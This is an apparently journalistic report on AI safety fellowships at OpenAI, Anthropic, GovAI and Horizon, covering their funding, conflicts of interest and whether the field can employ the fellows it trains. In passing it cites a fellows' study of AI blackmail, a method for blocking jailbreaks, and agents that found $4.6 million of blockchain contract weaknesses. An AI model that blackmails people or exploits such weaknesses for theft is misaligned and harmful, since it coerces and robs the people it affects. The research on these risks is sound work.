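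The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the New Yorker published an investigation, which found that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. Temporary outside researchers without access to internal systems may do useful work, but they can't do what those teams could, and a company shouldn't count them as replacements.

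### What fellows learn from a company

Fellows usually have to get a job at a company before they can learn its codebase or study its unreleased models. OpenAI gives its fellows no internal access, and Li and Wichers tested their idea on Chinese models that anyone can download.

Fellows get mentors who work with the newest models and can warn them that the next model will make a research question irrelevant, which a professor outside the company may not know. Fellows also get far more computing power than students. Anthropic's monthly computing allowance for one fellow is 30 times what Harvard offered a whole group for its final project.

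Some of their work is also used in practice. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) using only a few examples of it. Anthropic calls this work a key part of the safeguards on its models in a higher risk category. Other fellows released free tools for making attribution graphs, one of the methods ARENA added to its course in May 2026.

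### GovAI in London and Washington

GovAI's fellows spend three months on a supervised research project of their choice. They also attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and meet people who work in the field. In 2025, GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The higher figure fits better with the report's other figures, which include a 125% increase from 2024 and a plan for about 100 fellows in 2026, "nearly" 25% more than in 2025. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every place, so it must have turned away many people who could do the work.

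GovAI reported that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. This measure is stricter than the ones most programmes use, because it excludes temporary posts and allows a full year for the job search. The figure covers only earlier, smaller cohorts, because none of the 2025 fellows had been finished for a year when GovAI reported it. Recent fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

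GovAI also had 15 research scholars in one-year posts in 2025. It lends some of them to public bodies, including Britain's science and technology department and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. GovAI spent $11.9 million in total that year and doesn't report the cost of the fellowships separately. Its main funders include Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

### A Horizon placement

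Horizon places people directly in the offices that make or influence policy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advert, counts more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027:

| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Host |
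|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | think tank |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, federal agency or think tank |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Congress, federal agency or think tank |

Horizon adds $20,000 for benefits and professional development, and some fellows can renew for a second term. Applicants answer written questions, provide references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, but the strongest candidates know a technology well.

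Most people who applied by 30 August 2026 should have had an answer by the end of November. Fellows train online from January to March 2027, part time so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and spend a weekend meeting people in Washington. In April and May they approach possible hosts with Horizon's help, and most start in the summer, about ten months after the application deadline. This is slow for a scheme about fast-moving technology. Horizon has a quicker scheme for people with government experience, who need less preparation.

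Nearly every fellow finds a host, but this isn't strong evidence of quality, since Horizon pays the salary and the host gets an expert for free. Over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, which is stronger evidence because someone else has to pay them. Many would probably have tried for such jobs anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an early assessment for donors, found that every fellow interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but concluded that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

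Working in a government office can teach fellows why some proposals advance and others don't, which is hard to learn in a classroom. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, hosted a Horizon fellow. During that time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, his office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Anyone working in his office could have seen how useful it is to have an ally in the other party and a larger bill to attach a proposal to.

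### Who chooses the questions?

Anthropic's mentors propose projects that have to fit the company's priorities, so a fellow is unlikely to spend four months asking whether Anthropic should be building such powerful models at all. The programme has also expanded beyond safety. Its five tracks now include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, both of which could help make models more capable. Another track covers economics and, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), policy. That could leave room for broader questions, though Anthropic still selects the fellows.

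Fellows have published results that are uncomfortable for the industry, including Anthropic. One is the blackmail study. In another study, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts, which shows that automated theft could be profitable. Outsiders can check this work because it is public.

But Anthropic chose these examples, and up to 35% of fellows have published nothing from their fellowship. Their projects may still be under way, or may have failed or produced unwelcome results. Anthropic could remove the doubt by listing every project when it starts and reporting what became of it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

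### Hiring the critics

A company that hires more than a third of its fellows takes on some people who might otherwise have criticised it from outside. They gain influence over its models, but they also draw a salary from it and have colleagues they don't want to let down.

Some people who join AI companies still criticise them publicly. Joe Benton, one of the potential mentors in Anthropic's advert, left the company's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which independently evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a similar warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained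 at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. Bengio (2026) argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release. He quotes Coxon on an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which staff expect the race to continue and just try to make their own part of it safer. Bengio admits that he once reasoned similarly, playing down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved.

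Yoshua Bengio wants such people to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting too, though not on behalf of shareholders.

The main reason to stay, which Bengio himself gives, is that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most worried researchers leave, the less worried ones will decide how to test the next model. Outside evaluators also need people inside who will argue for giving them access. But these arguments hold only if the people who stay can change decisions, and Benton and Coxon chose to leave after seeing the inside.

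The letter is addressed to staff, but a fellow with a job offer faces the same choice. The choice is easier for the fellow, who has no senior position to give up and can take four months of training to an independent organisation. Bengio's argument is therefore a better reason to turn down the job than to turn down the fellowship.

### Private money in public offices

Critics of Horizon object to its sources of funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million,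 to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that critics feared the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology firms now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for such fellows to help write AI laws. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, complained in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping federal policy to benefit their funders.

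Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and leaves the host in charge of their work. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' views on export controls vary widely, and some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot argues that society can't rely only on companies to govern AI, and that government lacks independent expertise.

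The balance between parties addresses concerns about party bias, but the critics are more worried about which subjects get attention. A donor who pays for AI specialists can get Congress to think more about AI without instructing anyone. Two fellows' profiles mention work on export controls, which Anthropic and many people in effective altruism support, but this is far from proof that a donor directed the work. Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had helped with the chip bill.

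The critics' other main example is Ben Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how he went to the White House from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which Moskovitz's main grantmaking organisation funded almost entirely at the time. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China. But his arrangement was different, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The next administration rescinded the chip export rule, so whatever influence he had didn't last.

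Federal agencies could reimburse Horizon in the same way. However, Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and says this protects its independence. So private donors pay people who work on public policy. Training officials already in their jobs would avoid this. GovAI planned to open its 12-week, part-time policy course to congressional and executive staff in autumn 2026. These staff would keep their public salaries, although GovAI would still decide what to teach them.

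## Whether the field can employ the people it trains

By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026. That is about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers can get hundreds of applications for a single job, yet some of their jobs stay unfilled for months.

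*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) collects what people in the field published about hiring over the previous three years. The best-known numbers are based on little evidence.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 | organisers of a new programme for non-researchers, who published no breakdown |
| many acceptance rates below 3% | Zurek's own research, unpublished when she wrote |
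| 670 applications for one job | one employer, in an interview |
| posts open for months | several people's accounts in the same set of interviews, with no count |

A fellowship's acceptance rate can be much lower than the share of applicants who get a place somewhere. Suppose ten fellowships have 30 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all ten. Each fellowship accepts 3% of them, but if nobody takes two places, 30% get one. Some fellowships also leave places empty, which Zurek thinks may mean that they can't find enough applicants who meet their basic requirements.

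### How many jobs there are

Nobody counts new jobs in AI safety, but growth rates allow a rough estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts growth at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. With McAleese's totals of 600 technical and 500 other staff, those rates give about 275 new jobs a year. This is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had its present number of staff from the year it opened, so his rates miss hiring by existing organisations. If the field has 3,000 people and grows by 25% a year, Kidd's rate for research staff in *AI safety undervalues founders*, it would add 750 jobs a year.

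About three to nine people finish a fellowship for every new job. The ratio of fellows seeking work to openings is lower, since people leaving jobs also create openings and some fellows go back to a degree, but fellows would still outnumber openings.

Job adverts suggest the same. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, also by Zurek, covers the adverts for AI safety and security on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. There were about 1,200 a year, and many don't suit a typical fellow. Of the 645 adverts from AI companies, 49% listed information security skills and only 37% listed research skills. The board misses jobs that employers fill privately, and one advert can lead to several hires.

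Few adverts are for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open jobs from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, had a title such as "junior" or "fellow" or asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had senior titles. Most of the rest gave no sign of seniority, so some of those might also be open to beginners. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* noted the same lack of entry-level posts in 2025.

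*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more hopeful. It reports that, except in technical research, several employers would hire someone with one to three years of relevant experience and a BlueDot course or a fellowship. The employers had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Few research fellowships train chiefs of staff, and none can do much about whether applicants speak Mandarin or hold European citizenship.

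### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. He reports impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose the organisations.

His main finding is a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Even an employer with money for more staff can give each senior researcher only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so employers hold out for candidates who hardly need supervising. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on talks with more than ten hiring managers, likewise found that the managers want people who can lead work independently, though they didn't insist on years of experience in AI safety.

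Employers recognise such people mainly by having worked with them, or through a reference from a colleague they trust. Teichman found that this experience or reference counts for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. This helps explain how a post can attract hundreds of applicants and stay empty. Some of them may well be good enough, but the employer has no evidence about them that it trusts.

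Supervision is one obstacle to hiring. Another is approval for new posts, which some large organisations couldn't get even though they had room for more people. AI companies also tend to use their own engineers to fill jobs that involve building safety research into products, because outsiders can't learn the systems involved.

Technical candidates most often lack research taste. Employers also want people who can navigate a large shared codebase and judge when code has to last and when a quick version will do. Policy candidates may understand the technology but not which agency regulates what, or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also need to explain technical matters to non-experts, work with opponents and accept partial wins.

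The employers had six suggestions for training programmes:

- longer trials than a three-month fellowship allows
- four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research
- a standard form on which mentors assess each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence
- practice on large shared codebases
- placements inside real policy work
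- broader teaching about AI forecasting, the economics of computing and which dangers are plausible

The standard form would be the easiest to introduce. One employer complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and asking everyone the same questions would make references easier to compare. But the form would not help people who never get a mentor. MATS also has an interest here, since it runs a fellowship and ends its account of the interviews by asking for donations.

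### The arithmetic of supervision

A shortage of supervisors limits hiring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has 300 supervisors who can each supervise three juniors at a time, and that a junior needs two years of supervision.

places for juniors = 300 × 3 = 900

openings a year = 900 ÷ 2 = 450

If 2,000 fellows want these 450 jobs, 1,550 will miss out, however good they are. If each supervisor could manage a fourth junior, there would be 600 openings a year. Alternatively, if juniors became independent after one year instead of two, there would be 900. If a tenth of each year's 450 recruits eventually become supervisors, each intake will add 45 supervisors and about 68 openings a year.

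Fellowships can grow faster than junior jobs because they take little of a mentor's time. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A fellow may meet a mentor for an hour a week, and a researcher who can do that for three months may not have time to supervise an employee for two years.

Some people blame funding rather than supervision. In the discussion under *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an article by someone who had struggled to enter the field, one reader argues that there isn't enough money for more jobs. Another replies that donors have plenty of money but too few people to vet projects. The second view fits an estimate, cited by Zurek, that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. If that view is right, more money would help only after funders had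 hired more staff to distribute it.

### Where fellows go

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had listed one of nine fellowships. He recorded which other fellowships they had done and made a quick estimate of how many now worked in AI safety.

The estimate was about 80%, close to what MATS reports for its own alumni, and most of those people worked at non-profits. A further 4.5% of the total, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay warns that these figures only indicate a direction. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye what counted as AI safety. The data include some people still on a fellowship and leave out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have changed field are probably less likely to mention it.

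The 80% rate also seems unlikely to hold for the fellows of 2026. If it did, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter the field in a year, at least twice the higher estimate of new jobs. Unless the field is growing much faster than anyone has measured, either the rate will fall or many of these people will live on grants and further fellowships.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
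|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

All nine fellowships are meant to lead straight to a job, so Clay finds it inefficient that 11% of fellows went on to a second fellowship. A reader saw no problem, since some people need three months to change career and others need six. Both could be right about different people, but profiles don't show whether someone chose a second fellowship or settled for it. The true figure is probably higher than 11%, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles and the newest fellows have had little time to start another.

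### Train more people, or different people?

Asya Bergal, who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, thinks the field should put more effort into bringing people in. She argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who spends a short time getting an equally talented friend into the field adds the friend's whole career to it. She believes many of the people that organisations such as Apollo, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams are hiring would do more good by founding training programmes or running events.

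The argument depends on the friend finding work that nobody else would have done. If there are only 450 openings, employers will fill them with or without the friend, so the field gains only the difference between the friend's work and that of the person who would otherwise have got the job. That difference may be large, but it is much less than the value of a whole career's work.

Bergal's argument works better for people who create jobs, which is why Kidd wants more founders. He reports that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 50% a year, twice the rate for research staff. One critic replied that the big AI companies can already employ plenty of people. The critic also feared that inexperienced founders would sell those companies simulated tasks for training their models, which might make matters worse.

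Others would rather train managers and generalists, who run programmes, finances, hiring or whole organisations. There are more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other kinds of work, with around 300 places in 2026. Zurek found that 52% of 349 adverts for leadership jobs asked for management skills and under 9% asked for research. A good research manager also eases the shortage of supervision, because a senior researcher who has one may be able to take on a fourth junior. Zurek points out that such a manager needn't be a great researcher. However, one person with long experience of hiring for technical teams would still choose a former researcher over someone with a business degree, because a researcher can learn to manage more easily than a manager can learn enough about the technology to set priorities.

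The third option is to recruit people who already have the experience. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests inviting successful mid-career professionals to a weekend workshop, paying for their career change and then matching them with co-founders. The plan is modelled on a recent event for champion debaters, whom the organisers picked from competition results instead of waiting for applications. A sceptical reader thought some of the present obstacles usefully filter for commitment, though he accepted that they also keep out people with families.

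Eighteen experienced professionals who had tried to enter the field described those obstacles in interviews in 2026. They had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law and government. One, applying for a job managing a small team, went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort, and five put their energy into their own projects. Most of the 18 had come forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about the problem, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented.

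The employers in the same project disagreed about the quality of applicants. One routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Employers also disagree about how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. Some say a few weeks, but a critic who replied to the interviewers' first article, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, suspected that people who say this "have low standards".

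Some employers suggested to MATS a paid four-week trial, which would settle many of these disagreements one candidate at a time and take much less time than an eight-month selection process. But a parent with a secure job may not be able to leave it for a month on the chance of a new one.

### Stop applying and start working

Applications take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone, without getting an offer. The general form took four hours, questions for particular mentors took 13, a coding test took two and a work test took three.

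*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is for people who expect powerful AI soon, have had many rejections, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. It recommends choosing a danger to work on and one to three ways of reducing it, finding out who already works on those, and offering those people specific help for free. Its writer spent about seven months mostly on applications before giving up on them.

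Volunteering without being asked can lead to a larger role. A reader who ran a website of AI safety resources handed the whole organisation to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had already been improving it unprompted. Volunteering also gives employers the evidence they trust most, which is experience of working with the person. Barnes found that employers strongly recommend publishing projects for a similar reason.

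Several readers objected that few people can afford to work unpaid. One advised having savings for at least six months beyond what the plan requires, and not volunteering as a first job. Others suggested keeping a job and spending four to eight hours a week on a project. Lobbying is a poor choice for a first project because someone without contacts or experience can do harm. Volunteers also need feedback, often from the same senior people who are too busy to supervise juniors, so volunteering would stop working as a route if thousands of fellows tried it at once.

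### What automation does to junior jobs

The employers Teichman interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Many currently want what he calls iterators, researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expect people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the experiments. Employers also say senior engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice when the agents' code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

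Anthropic's figures support the first part of this forecast: its Claude models were writing 80% of its code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their work had completely changed in three years, and teams are now moving towards agents that build entire features independently. A newcomer whose main skill is turning someone else's plan into code has little to offer such a team.

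Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to program. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But people from every major occupation completed coding tasks, which is encouraging for a lawyer or biologist who wants to move into AI safety but can't program well.

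AI models are weaker at research that has no set plan. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, discusses a study in which agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' weaknesses, and plans regular tests to see how quickly better training can overcome them. On 17 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI announced in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own staff, and that none had met its standard for an employee.

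So the employers seem right that judgement is now worth more than execution, but judgement may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A reader of Bergal's article guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. In reply to a related worry, Bergal said that many newcomers, even some students, do useful work within a year. Another reader thought that most of the field's effect comes from explaining the risks and helping governments and companies to coordinate, which automation threatens less.

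Automation could increase or reduce the number of junior openings. In the invented example, if supervisors gave some of the work to agents and took two juniors each instead of three, openings would fall from 450 to 300 a year. If agents also helped those juniors become independent in one year instead of two, there would be 600 openings a year. That increase is less likely if agents also run the routine experiments that juniors used to learn from. Fellowships could replace some of that practice by having fellows check agents' work, for instance by finding the flaws in badly designed code that an agent wrote.
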